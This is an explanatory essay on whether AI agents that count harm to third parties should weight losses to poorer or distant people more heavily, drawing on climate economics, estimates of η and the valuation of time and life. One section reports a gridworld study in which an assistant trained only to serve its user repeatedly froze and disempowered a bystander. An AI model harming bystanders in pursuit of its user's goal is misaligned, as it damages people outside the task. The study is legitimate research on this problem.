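# Should an AI assistant give more weight to harms that fall on poorer or distant people?

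## An assistant that counts harm to other people

The first widely used AI assistants mostly answered questions and drafted text. Newer ones, often called agents, can also open web pages, fill in forms and spend the user's money. Many of these actions affect people who didn't ask for them. A flight adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, a detour sends a car past someone's bedroom window, and a dishwasher that starts at six in the evening adds to the load on a power grid at a busy hour. An assistant could account for such effects by subtracting a penalty from the benefit to the user before it chooses. Whoever designs the penalty then has to decide whether a loss to a poor person should count more than an equal loss to a rich one. Economists who estimate the damage from greenhouse gases have argued over the same question for decades. Some of them multiply losses by an equity weight, a factor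 that rises as the income of the person harmed falls.

Agents of this kind are already on sale. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights through an ordinary web browser. Booking.com now has an agent called Lola that books trips, restaurants and concert tickets (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). Some sellers resist AI agents, and United Airlines has banned them from booking on customers' behalf (Stoltz, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, 2026).

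### Small harms in large numbers

Navigation apps have steered drivers for years, so their side effects are easier to see than those of newer assistants. An app looks for the quickest route for each driver, which sometimes runs through a residential street. One extra car there bothers nobody much, but when thousands of drivers get the same advice, residents get jams, noise and pollution on a road not designed for through traffic. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) adds that the road surface wears out sooner, at local expense, and that the queues can delay access to hospitals. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until people could not get out of their driveways.

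Each of those drivers got the service they wanted. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that systems can still produce harmful results together when each behaves as intended.

Carbon dioxide harms people over a much wider area than traffic does. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024) cites research in which a city's emissions rose as more of its vehicles followed navigation apps' suggestions. Small choices can also add up to a benefit. Google Maps recommends the route that burns the least fuel when it adds only a little driving time (in Google's example, 14 minutes instead of 12). Google estimates in *Making AI helpful for everyone, including the planet* that such choices avoided more than 3 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, roughly what 700,000 petrol cars emit in a year. Google also makes thermostats that build a heating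 and cooling schedule around a household's routine, and a similar scheduler could in principle shift consumption to hours when electricity is cleaner.

A diffuse harm is small for each person but spread over many people, none of whom is party to the action that causes it. Reducing one diffuse harm can increase another. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* notes that green routing can cut carbon dioxide but increase people's exposure to nitrogen oxides, which are local air pollutants. The benefit is then global, but the harm falls on people who live or walk along the greener route. An assistant that weighs the benefit against the harm takes a position, knowingly or not, on how much those people count.

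### Aligned with the user or with society

Researchers use the word alignment for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Much of their writing leaves open which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate two cases. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anybody else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. By these definitions an app that clears a driver's path through Leonia can be directly aligned and socially misaligned at once. (Korinek and Balwit's "operator" is whoever creates, runs and controls the system. With a consumer assistant the user and the company share that role, and the company may have policies of its own about third parties.)

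The two kinds of alignment differ over external costs, also called negative externalities, which are costs that an action imposes on people who have neither agreed to it nor been compensated. For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment means giving these costs the weight that society would give them, which does not require reducing them to zero. A system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs, and most societies permit a company to win customers from a rival with its AI, although this hurts the rival.

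There is some experimental evidence that an assistant built to serve one person will do so at another's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. Walls and boxes get in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant only to help the user. They then measured the bystander's "empowerment", roughly how much the bystander's moves affect what happens over the next three steps, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acts at random.

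They ran this on 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and with two definitions of help. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box at any time and could also freeze the bystander for three turns. When this assistant was trained to infer the user's goal and serve it, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near, and the rate reached 96%. The rate was 27% when it was trained to widen the user's options in general. The harm therefore depended heavily on the objective, and greater ability did not reliably make it worse.

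The bystander's losses were not part of the assistant's objective, so nothing in training discouraged them. The same mechanism applies to real booking agents and to diffuse harm, but a grid of 25 squares is no basis for estimating how often a real agent hurts strangers. The bystander is also a single neighbour who may lose a good deal, whereas in diffuse harm very many people each lose very little.

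Yang and colleagues also tested an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts, the assistant had disempowered the bystander when it served the user alone. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse. The researchers see no ground truth about whom to prioritise when setting the weights.

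### User benefit minus a penalty

The simplest way to bring other people into an assistant's choices is to give each available option a score:

score = benefit to the user − penalty

penalty = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Here h₁ is the money value of the harm that the option does to the first affected person, h₂ the harm to the second, and so on for everyone affected except the user. The assistant picks the option with the highest score. Other kinds of optimiser already use this method. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025), for example, considers a scheduling program that raised productivity but reduced encounters between colleagues, and corrects it by adding a penalty for the lost interactions.

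Adding up harms as different as noise, delay and carbon emissions requires a common unit, and economists normally use money. They price a harm by estimating willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to avoid it. This method can be applied even to things that nobody buys or sells. For example, *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) cites a large sample in which the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warning labels on sugary drinks. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Someone with very little cannot offer much for a quiet street, however badly the noise disturbs them.

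Economists can value the harm from carbon dioxide using the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne. Sunstein suggests that AI-powered "choice engines", which recommend products to consumers, could include this cost when ranking cars. He uses $100 a tonne for simplicity. The engine might include the cost by default or only when the buyer asks. It might also show the rankings with and without it.

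Suppose an assistant is comparing two flights and prices the harm from carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne. The first flight is $40 cheaper for the user but emits 0.3 tonnes more, which adds $30 of harm, so it is still better by $10. Spread evenly over eight billion people, that $30 would be less than a millionth of a cent each, which nobody could notice. An assistant that ignored every harm too small to notice would therefore ignore the whole $30 at every booking. Ten million such bookings would add 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or $300 million of damage.

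Harm from carbon is easier to count in one respect, because at this scale each tonne does about as much damage as the one before. With traffic, the right penalty for one more diverted car depends on how many are already there, since the first does next to no harm and the thousandth may block a driveway. An assistant looking at a single trip may not have that number. Engineers at Google have begun to study routing that takes the whole network into account. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) compares this approach with the way aviation manages airspace.

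In the formula above, a dollar of harm adds a dollar to the penalty whoever bears it. This kind of unweighted sum also underlies the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners from a change could compensate the losers. The unweighted sum is hard to defend as neutral, even though it involves no explicit judgement about rich and poor. Korinek and Balwit point out that maximising total consumption means maximising efficiency with no regard to distribution. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related point about averages in general, which is that choosing uniform weights is still a statement about how value should be distributed.

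### Whether a poor person's dollar should count for more

The alternative is to multiply each person's harm by an equity weight before adding:

penalty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each w depends on the income of the person harmed, and setting every w to 1 gives the unweighted sum again. In the flight example, suppose the damage falls mostly on poor people and the weights average 2. The $30 of harm then counts as $60 in the penalty, the more expensive flight comes out ahead by $20, and a user who follows the recommendation pays $40 more than under the unweighted sum.

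Weighting can reverse the ranking of public policies in the same way. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) compares two policies that cost the same. One moves 1,000 people from level 2 of a scale to level 3, and the other moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The second ranks higher by headcount, but the paper's median weights are 100 for the step from 2 to 3 and 50 for the step from 8 to 9, so the first policy scores 100,000 points and the second 75,000.

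Given that an assistant applies a penalty for harm to third parties, should the penalty be larger for a dollar of harm to a poor person than for a dollar of harm to a rich one? Should it also depend on how far away the person lives?

Whether an assistant should have a penalty for harm to other people is a separate question from how to weight those harms. Kolt approaches AI agents through the law of agency, which concerns people who act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Someone who takes loyalty to the user very strictly may want no penalty, in which case the question of weights doesn't arise. Someone else may want the penalty to include the full external cost of every flight and still insist that a dollar of harm counts the same whoever bears it.

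The question also concerns harm measured in dollars, which is different from the amount of suffering. If an aircraft keeps two people awake for the same length of time, and the richer one would pay ten times as much to avoid it, that person's lost sleep counts ten times as much as the other's in an unweighted sum.

In an unweighted sum that covers everyone, a dollar of flood damage on another continent counts the same as a dollar of damage next door. Many people feel they owe more to those close to them, which would argue for giving strangers abroad a lower weight. The case for a higher weight usually draws on the fact that many of the distant people harmed by climate change are poor, so it depends on their income rather than their distance.

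Korinek and Balwit's notion of social alignment requires an AI system to respect the rankings on which a society generally agrees. They accept that social preferences cannot guide the system where people genuinely disagree. People seem to disagree in this way about how much more a poor person's dollar should count, so social alignment does not settle the question.

Equity-weighted penalties for AI assistants are still a proposal, borrowed from climate economics, and no assistant on the market is known to use them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) sketches the nearest precedent in AI research, a "caring coefficient" attached to each person whom an AI agent may affect. In its example, the agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit. Each step loses the walker a point, and Alice loses 20 points if anyone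 walks on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice no weight cuts across the flower bed. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice it walks round, and with a coefficient of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence that protects the flowers. The paper mentions that a designer could set higher coefficients for people who can expect to do worst, which comes close to an equity weight, although it measures expected reward rather than income. The fence also forces Bob to take the longer path, so part of the burden of giving Alice extra weight falls on another third party.

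## How an equity weight is calculated

Equity weights are based on the premise that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the richer that person is. Economists call this gain in well-being the marginal utility of income. Whether the premise obliges anyone to favour the poor is a moral question, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on the answer. Once an analyst has decided how fast marginal utility falls as income rises, they can calculate the weight in a few steps.

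### From well-being to a weight

Let c be the amount a person consumes in a year, in dollars. Economists usually represent that person's well-being, or utility, by the function

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a fixed number, typically between 1 and 2. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, takes its place. For η above 1 the formula gives negative numbers, which is harmless because only differences in utility matter.

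The slope of the function is the marginal utility of a dollar:

u′(c) = c^(−η)

Doubling consumption multiplies marginal utility by 2^(−η), which is one half at η = 1 and one quarter at η = 2.

Now suppose that an action costs this person a small amount h. The loss of utility is roughly the slope times the loss, or c^(−η) × h. This figure is in units of utility, and nobody can compare it with the price of a flight. So the analyst picks a reference income and divides by marginal utility at that income, which turns the loss back into dollars, as someone with the reference income would value them. With income standing in for consumption, the weight is

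w = (income / reference income)^(−η)

and the penalty is, as before, the sum of weight times harm.

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) applied such weights to climate damage, using the same formula with a group's median income in place of an individual's. The table gives the weight for several incomes.

| Income relative to the reference | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
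| Double | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One half | 2 | 2.38 | 2.64 | 4 |
| One third | 3 | 3.95 | 4.66 | 9 |
| One tenth | 10 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 100 |

Raising η from 1 to 2 doubles the weight for someone on half the reference income and multiplies it by ten for someone on a tenth. A dispute over η therefore matters fairly little for a detour through a town where most incomes are similar, but a great deal for carbon dioxide, which harms people all over the world. The weight also has no upper limit. Someone on a hundredth of the reference income gets a weight of 100 at η = 1 and 10,000 at η = 2.

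At η = 0 every weight is 1, which gives the unweighted sum.

The formula treats any two people with the same income as gaining the same from a dollar, even if one of them is ill or supports four children. British guidance corrects for household size by using "equivalised" income, but this doesn't account for other differences, such as illness.

Analysts rarely know individual incomes, and an assistant would know even less. It might have an average for a district or a country, but the weight for an average income is not the average of the individual weights. Suppose a district has two residents, one with half the reference income and the other with 1.5 times it. Their average income equals the reference, which suggests a weight of 1. But at η = 1.4 their own weights are 2.64 and 0.57, so the correct weight is 1.60 if they share the harm equally and 2.64 if the poorer resident bears all of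 it. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, show that for public projects in general, a group's weight is the average of its members' weights, with each member counted in proportion to their share of the effect. (HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, commissioned the review. The Green Book is its guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of public projects.) Choosing a mean or median income for the group is therefore partly a guess about who in the group is harmed.

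### When the loss is large

Multiplying the slope by the loss is accurate only if the slope hardly changes during the loss. When someone loses a large part of their income, each further dollar hurts more than the one before, so the formula understates the total. At η = 1.4, the true loss of utility exceeds the result the formula gives by 0.7% when a person loses 1% of their income, by about 8% when they lose 10%, and by 60% when they lose half. At η = 2, the true loss of utility from losing half is twice what the formula gives.

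The remedy is to go back a step and compute the whole change in utility:

weighted harm = [u(c) − u(c − h)] / u′(reference income)

This version also works for harms with no market price. If h is the person's willingness to pay to avoid the harm, paying h would leave them exactly as well off as suffering it, so u(c) − u(c − h) is the utility lost to the harm. For public projects large enough to change the economy's growth, Freeman and Groom similarly recommend calculating welfare in full instead of using a standard discount rate.

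Diffuse harms seem small enough for the simple formula to be safe to use. For example, the harm from one flight's carbon dioxide is spread over the whole world, so the formula is practically exact.

Greenhouse gases complicate this calculation because they do some of their damage by making rare, heavy losses slightly more likely. Suppose a tonne raises by one in a billion the chance that a flood costs a household half its yearly income. The expected loss in dollars is tiny, but the household's expected loss of utility is 60% more than the simple formula gives at η = 1.4, because a flood would take half its income all at once. Whoever builds the penalty has to know whether h is the household's willingness to pay to avoid the extra risk, which would already include that 60%, or an average repair bill, which would not.

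### The reference income as a unit

The weight is (reference income)^η × (income)^(−η). The first factor is the same for everyone, so changing the reference income multiplies every weighted figure by the same number, as switching from dollars to yen would, and no ranking changes. Prest and colleagues point out that this holds only if the analyst weights all costs and benefits using the same reference income.

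In the flight example from the previous section, the cheaper flight saves the user $40 and does $30 of extra harm. Suppose the user earns $80,000, the people harmed earn $20,000 each, and η = 1.

| Reference income | Weighted harm | Weighted saving | Unweighted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| $40,000 | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| $80,000 | $120 | $40 | $40 |

The weighted harm is three times the weighted saving in every row, so comparing the two always favors the more expensive flight. An assistant that compared the weighted harm with the unweighted saving would choose the cheaper flight in the top row and the more expensive one in the other two. The flights and the people are the same in every row, so its choice would depend on an arbitrary unit.

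The unweighted saving is correct only in the bottom row, where the reference income is the user's own and the user's weight is 1. The earlier version of this example compared $60 of weighted harm with the full $40 saving, which is correct only for a user at the reference income. Governments base their weights on domestic incomes for the same reason. Prest and colleagues hold that US median income is the appropriate reference for comparing weighted climate damage with costs that fall on Americans, and the German government uses German income for its own estimates. A designer who uses a weighted figure from another country has to use its reference income too, or convert the figure. At η = 1.4, halving the reference income means dividing the figure by 2.64.

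A subtler version of the mistake arises over time. The Green Book's weights use national median income as the reference, but its discount rate is based on average consumption. At any one date, this difference only scales every weight by the same factor. In the distribution that Freeman and Groom use to illustrate British incomes, the mean is 1.2 times the median, so weights based on the mean are 20% higher at η = 1 and 44% higher at η = 2. But if the median grows more slowly than the mean, as it has in Britain over the past 30 years or so, that factor rises over time. In one of their illustrations, average consumption grows by 2% a year and median income by 1.6%. At η = 1.3, benefits 60 years away would then need to be about 36% higher to correct for the mismatch.

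### Estimating η

Nobody can observe η directly. Economists infer it from behaviour, from institutions or from what people report, and each method needs further assumptions before it gives a number. Freeman and Groom collect the British evidence, much of it from a 2019 analysis by Groom and Maddison. (The first of these is the same Groom who co-wrote the review.)

η can be estimated from what people spend on insurance. If marginal utility falls quickly, a dollar is worth far more to a person after a fire than before it, so they will pay well over the expected loss for cover. From British spending on insurance other than life and health, Groom and Maddison inferred an η of about 2.19. This is the highest of the main British estimates and probably the least relevant here, because buying insurance also depends on the terms of the contract, how much cash people have available and whether they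 misjudge the risk.

Saving gives a lower figure. When interest rates rise, people gain by postponing consumption, but if their marginal utility falls steeply they won't postpone much, because they dislike having lean years followed by fat ones. In the standard model,

growth of consumption ≈ (interest rate − δ) / η

where δ is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which people discount future well-being merely because it is in the future. If the interest rate exceeds δ by three percentage points and consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5. British data give about 1.58. The model describes a single household that can borrow and save freely, and the data come from millions that can't.

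A third method reads η from income tax. It starts from the hypothesis that governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility, which leads to

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

Tax rates of 20% on average and 30% on the last pound of income would imply an η of 1.6, while a flat tax would imply exactly 1. Groom and Maddison get 1.515 from the contemporary British tax schedule and about 1.57 from the schedules of 1949 to 2010. Tax schedules are an appealing source because they are collective decisions about rich and poor, close to the decisions equity weights are meant to inform. But governments also set them to raise revenue, limit avoidance, keep people working and win elections, and no one can test the equal-sacrifice hypothesis separately from the utility function assumed with it.

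Life satisfaction surveys come closest to measuring marginal utility in its literal sense. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and estimate how quickly the gains in satisfaction shrink as income rises. Using the British Household Panel Survey, Layard and colleagues (2008) estimated an elasticity of marginal utility of about 1.32, with a margin of error that includes 1. The method works only if people with different incomes mean about the same thing by a score of seven.

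Finally, one can ask people who have studied the question. In a 2018 survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues, the mean recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1. Freeman and Groom ran their own survey for the review, which was open to anyone. The overall median was 1, and the median among experts was 1.4. Such answers are judgements about the other evidence, so they add little independent information.

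Groom and Maddison pooled their British estimates of η and got 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61 under one statistical model. A second model, which allows the true value to vary between methods, gives 1.59 and a wider interval, 1.36 to 1.83. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same η, but with only a handful of estimates, this is weak evidence that they do. The wider literature shows more disagreement. According to Freeman and Groom, estimates from domestic taxes commonly lie between 1 and 2, estimates from foreign aid can fall below 1, and estimates from experiments on risk and inequality can be considerably higher.

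The methods measure different things, so it isn't surprising that they disagree. A taxpayer can vote for steep taxes at home and little aid abroad without being wrong about marginal utility, because the votes also reflect the taxpayer's views about who is owed what. The disagreement has a large effect on the weights for people with low incomes. For a person with one tenth of the reference income, the weight is 10 at η = 1, about 32 at η = 1.5 and about 155 at the insurance figure of 2.19.

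The British evidence also comes almost entirely from income differences within one rich country. Applying it to people with a fiftieth of the British median income assumes that η stays constant down to that level. The formula builds in this assumption, but none of these estimates tests it.

The leaky-bucket thought experiment offers a different kind of check on η. It asks how much money could be lost in a transfer from a rich person to someone with half as much before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Freeman and Groom calculate that the limit is 50% at η = 1, 58% at 1.25, 65% at 1.5 and 75% at 2. Someone who finds it absurd to accept a 75% loss has a reason to reject η = 2, even if the insurance data support that value.

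### Values that governments have used

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget set η at 1.4 in the November 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidelines for federal agencies. Its analysts took the number from a review of evidence that included people's attitudes to risk and time. Prest and colleagues explain that agencies did not have to use income weights, but those that did had to apply them uniformly to all costs and benefits. That condition rules out the mistake in the flight table.

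British practice used two values of η at once. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February, set η (which it calls μ) at 1.0 while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, but the Green Book used 1.3 for distributional weights. Oddly, this means a pound gets a weight of 0.41 if it goes to a person living today on twice the reference income, but 0.5 if it goes to a later generation in which growth has made everyone twice as rich (before any discounting for time itself).

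Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026 that the Treasury use 1.25 for both purposes. They consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible and describe 1.25 as a deliberate choice within that range. It is below the pooled estimate of 1.53 because several of that estimate's inputs measure private choices about risk and saving.

The government has since cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The new rate does not indicate the value of η, because Freeman and Groom arrived at 3% by comparing several kinds of evidence, including bond yields and other governments' practice.

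### Risk, time and inequality

The same η can describe how a person feels about a gamble, how much less a dollar is worth to a richer future generation, and how much more it is worth to a poorer person alive today. Prest and colleagues list these three roles. The second enters through the standard formula for the discount rate,

discount rate = δ + η × growth rate of consumption

and it can pull against the third. Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year. People in 50 years will be about 2.7 times as rich as people now, and even with δ at zero a dollar of harm to them counts for 37 cents at η = 1 and 14 cents at η = 2. Over the same range, the weight on someone who has half the reference income today rises from 2 to 4. An assistant with a higher η would therefore charge more for noise outside a poor household tonight and less for damage to a prosperous generation later, which is one reason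 why weighted estimates of carbon damage don't simply climb as η rises.

Freeman and Groom accept that aversion to inequality between people and aversion to inequality between dates are different concepts, but they recommend a single value for both, as a convention that makes appraisals simpler and more transparent. A single value also lets appraisers correct the mismatch between median and mean without tracking how the median grows, because that growth drops out of the calculation only when the two values are the same.

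These are good reasons for a finance ministry to choose one number, but they don't make the three quantities equal. A person may refuse a fair bet because they dislike uncertainty, and that doesn't show how much a poorer neighbour would gain from the stake. For a penalty on harm to other people, the evidence from taxes and life satisfaction deserves more weight than the evidence from insurance and saving. The tax and life satisfaction evidence suggests a value between roughly 1.3 and 1.6.

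Even then, η may combine a fact with a value judgment. Freeman and Groom show that the fall in the social value of a dollar as income rises can have two parts. The first is diminishing marginal utility, and the second corresponds to prioritarianism, the view that gains in well-being matter more morally the worse off the recipient is. The two parts add together, so an η of 1 from marginal utility plus 0.4 from extra priority gives the same weight as an η of 1.4 from marginal utility alone. Estimates based on life satisfaction are meant to capture only the first part. Tax schedules may well reflect both, so a designer who takes η from taxes and then adds a bonus for the worst off could be counting the same concern twice.

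## Whether time, health and life are priced by income

An equity weight multiplies the money value of a harm, so its effect depends on how people calculate that value. A builder can quote for repairs to a flooded shop, but economists have to estimate a value for an hour in traffic, a week of asthma or an early death. If the estimate rises with the victim's income, a poor person's loss is valued below a rich person's, and the weight closes some or all of the gap. If economists use one value for everybody, the same weight puts the poor person's loss above the rich person's.

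### What an hour or a life costs

Transport economists usually value time as a share of earnings. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that use about 25% of the after-tax wage or 30% of the gross wage, and one that uses about 50% of the after-tax wage in low- and middle-income countries. An hour's delay would then be valued at $10 for someone who takes home $40 an hour, using the 25% rate, and at $2 for someone in a poorer country who takes home $4 an hour, using the 50% rate. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in setting and method, but a penalty based on these values would be much smaller for delaying the second person.

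Analysts price illness by the cost of treatment, the patient's lost earnings, or what people would pay to avoid it. All three tend to be higher where incomes are higher.

Analysts price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they work out from small risks. *The Use of Average Damages*, from the 2001 report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $10 to cut their own risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million to save one life on average, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. American agencies usually infer the figure from wages. If loggers' yearly risk of death is 0.05 percentage points higher than roofers' and they earn $5,000 more for it, the value is $5,000 divided by 0.0005, or $10 million.

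That second example is from Hemel's *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* (2022). The paper also estimates that if agencies followed willingness to pay, they would value a life in the richest 1% of Americans at 9 to 18 times as much as anyone else's. At the time, federal agencies avoided this by using the same dollar value for every American.

### Two streets

Hemel considers the two choices together. An analyst can let the value of a life rise with income or keep it the same for everyone, and can add up the results with or without weights. The four resulting combinations apply to noise and delay as well as to deaths.

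Suppose a navigation assistant has to send traffic down one of two streets, which have the same number of residents and would get the same noise. Residents earn $25,000 on one street and $100,000 on the other, and the reference income is $50,000. Each resident of the poorer street would pay $1 to avoid the noise, and each resident of the richer street would pay $4. The equal value for every resident is $2, the amount someone at the reference income would pay.

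| Value of the noise | Weights | Penalty per resident, poorer street | Penalty per resident, richer street | Where the cars go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | None | $1 | $4 | Poorer street |
| Equal $2 | None | $2 | $2 | Tie |
| Willingness to pay | η = 1 | $2 | $2 | Tie |
| Willingness to pay | η = 1.4 | $2.64 | $1.52 | Richer street |
| Equal $2 | η = 1 | $4 | $1 | Richer street |

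The top row is what Hemel calls textbook cost-benefit analysis. The second row shows the practice of American agencies, which value lives equally and apply no weights. The third and fourth rows are the usual form of weighted analysis. Hemel includes the last row's combination mainly for completeness and finds no good reason to use it.

The second and third rows agree because willingness to pay in this example is proportional to income. The richer residents have four times the income and would pay four times as much, and at η = 1 their weight is a quarter of their poorer neighbours'. The weight and the willingness to pay cancel, leaving $2 for everybody. The IPCC likewise notes that, for climate damage, using one average value for all countries implies income weights with η = 1.

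The last row therefore adjusts for fairness twice. Valuing the noise at $2 on both streets, so that poor people's quiet doesn't count for less, already applies a weight at η = 1. Weighting the $2 again makes the poorer street's quiet count four times as much as the richer street's, the reverse of the unweighted result.

But whether the last row is a mistake depends on where the $2 came from. If the houses on the poorer street have thin walls, its residents may be willing to pay $2 each, as much as people with four times their income. Then the $2 is their own valuation, unadjusted for fairness, and weights of 2 and 0.5 are correct. An assistant that receives only the number can't tell whether it has already been adjusted.

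Equal values can be used with an η above 1 without double counting. An equal value already includes the weight up to η = 1, so at η = 1.4 only the remaining 0.4 should be applied. That gives a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32, for someone on half the reference income, and 0.76 for someone on double. Multiplying each by $2 gives $2.64 and $1.52, the same as in the fourth row.

More generally, suppose willingness to pay is proportional to income raised to some power ε (epsilon), which economists call its income elasticity. Then

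weighted value of the harm ∝ income^(ε − η)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When ε equals η, the same harm counts equally whoever suffers it. When ε is larger, the harm counts for more if it happens to a rich person, and when η is larger it counts for more if it happens to a poor one. In the time example above, a tenfold difference in wages produced only a fivefold difference in the value of an hour, so a weight at η = 1 turns the poorer person's $2 into $20, twice the richer person's $10.

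### Who pays for the protection

Hemel's main worry about giving every life the same dollar value is that it can make poor people buy safety they would rather not pay for. For example, a rule might add $9 to the price of every car and save one life per million cars. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $10 per car, so the rule passes, even if buyers of cheap cars would pay only $5 for the same reduction in risk. Giving these buyers more weight doesn't change the result, because they bear the cost as well as getting the benefit. A weight of 2 raises the benefit to $20 and the cost to $18, so the rule still passes. At the buyers' own valuation, the weighted benefit would be only $10, and the rule would fail.

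The choice can reverse the verdict on a real regulation. Hemel examined a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new American cars. With values of life that rise with income as the Department of Transportation assumes, the rule imposes net costs on poorer people and gives net benefits to richer ones. With equal values, the poor gain and the rich lose. (Hemel also cites survey research in which poorer Americans often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than richer ones. Perhaps willingness to pay is a poor guide to which rules they want.)

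Diffuse harm is different because the people harmed don't pay for their protection. If an assistant gives more weight to noise on a poor street when it compares its user's options, the user gives up some money or time and the residents get a quieter evening. Putting a higher value on that quiet can hardly make the residents worse off, so most of Hemel's worry doesn't apply.

Valuing a harm at more than people would pay to avoid it can give them an outcome they like less when every option harms them. Say the assistant can either send cars past the poorer street or route them so that each resident spends an extra $1.50 on fuel. Each resident would pay only $1 to avoid the noise, so they would prefer the noise. An assistant that values the noise at $2 gives them the fuel bill instead, whether or not it also weights harms by income. Multiplying the residents' willingness to pay by a weight avoids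 this, because both harms get the same weight and the noise still counts as the smaller one.

Hemel ends up defending the agencies' practice of using equal values and no weights, while admitting that its theoretical basis is shaky. Two of the reasons also apply to an assistant. First, a government that publishes a lower price for poor people's lives tells them something harmful about their standing, whatever economists mean by the number. Second, weights require information about incomes, whereas equal values let an assistant treat noise, delay and deaths roughly as it would at η = 1 without knowing what anyone earns.

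Using equal values without weights works only for harms that have no market price. If a flood costs two households $100 each, an unweighted sum treats the losses as equal even when one household is ten times as rich as the other. An assistant using this method would in effect set η = 1 for a lost night's sleep and η = 0 for a lost $100. It is hard to think of a principle that supports both, but the method is still a better rule of thumb than weighting everything, which would adjust the value of sleep for income twice.

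### When a poor person's death counts for more

Suppose that the value of life rises in proportion to income, so that ε is 1. If the value is $10 million for someone at the reference income, it is $1 million for someone with a tenth of that income. In an unweighted sum, the richer person's death counts ten times as heavily as the poorer person's. If η is also 1, the poorer person's weight is 10 and both deaths count as $10 million. Hemel finds this combination attractive because the dollar values differ but every life has the same value in units of welfare.

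At η = 1.4, the poorer person's weight is 25.1, so their death counts as $25.1 million, about 2.5 times as much as the richer person's. For someone with a fiftieth of the reference income, the ratio is nearly 5.

This result is, in a sense, strange for a method based on diminishing marginal utility. People should be willing to pay for safety until spending another dollar would reduce their well-being by as much as the added safety would raise it. If being alive is worth the same to everybody and marginal utility falls as income^(−η), then willingness to pay must rise as income^η, so ε should equal η. ε may even be higher because, as the economist Louis Kaplow argued in a passage that Hemel quotes, a rich person has a more pleasant life to lose. An analyst who combines ε = 1 with η = 1.4 implicitly assumes that poor people get more well-being from being alive than rich people do.

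Few people would defend that assumption. A prioritarian can instead defend the number by treating the part of η above 1 as extra concern for the worse off. Both deaths are then equal losses of well-being, and the factor of 2.5 is the extra priority the poorer person receives. That moral view is coherent, but a designer should adopt it deliberately rather than inherit it from a value of η estimated from tax schedules. Anyone who wants all deaths to count equally can give every death the same value, with no income weight, and still use any η for losses of money.

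### The dispute of 1995

Economists and governments fought over these choices in public when the IPCC prepared its second major report. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, was the leading author of a chapter that estimated the worldwide cost of climate change. Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life*, published in New Scientist, that the chapter's economists valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. They based the figures on what people were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death.

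India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments that spring, calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the summary of the chapter. They wanted the same value for every life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the work and called the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised Britain's prime minister on the environment, considered the calculations "ludicrous".

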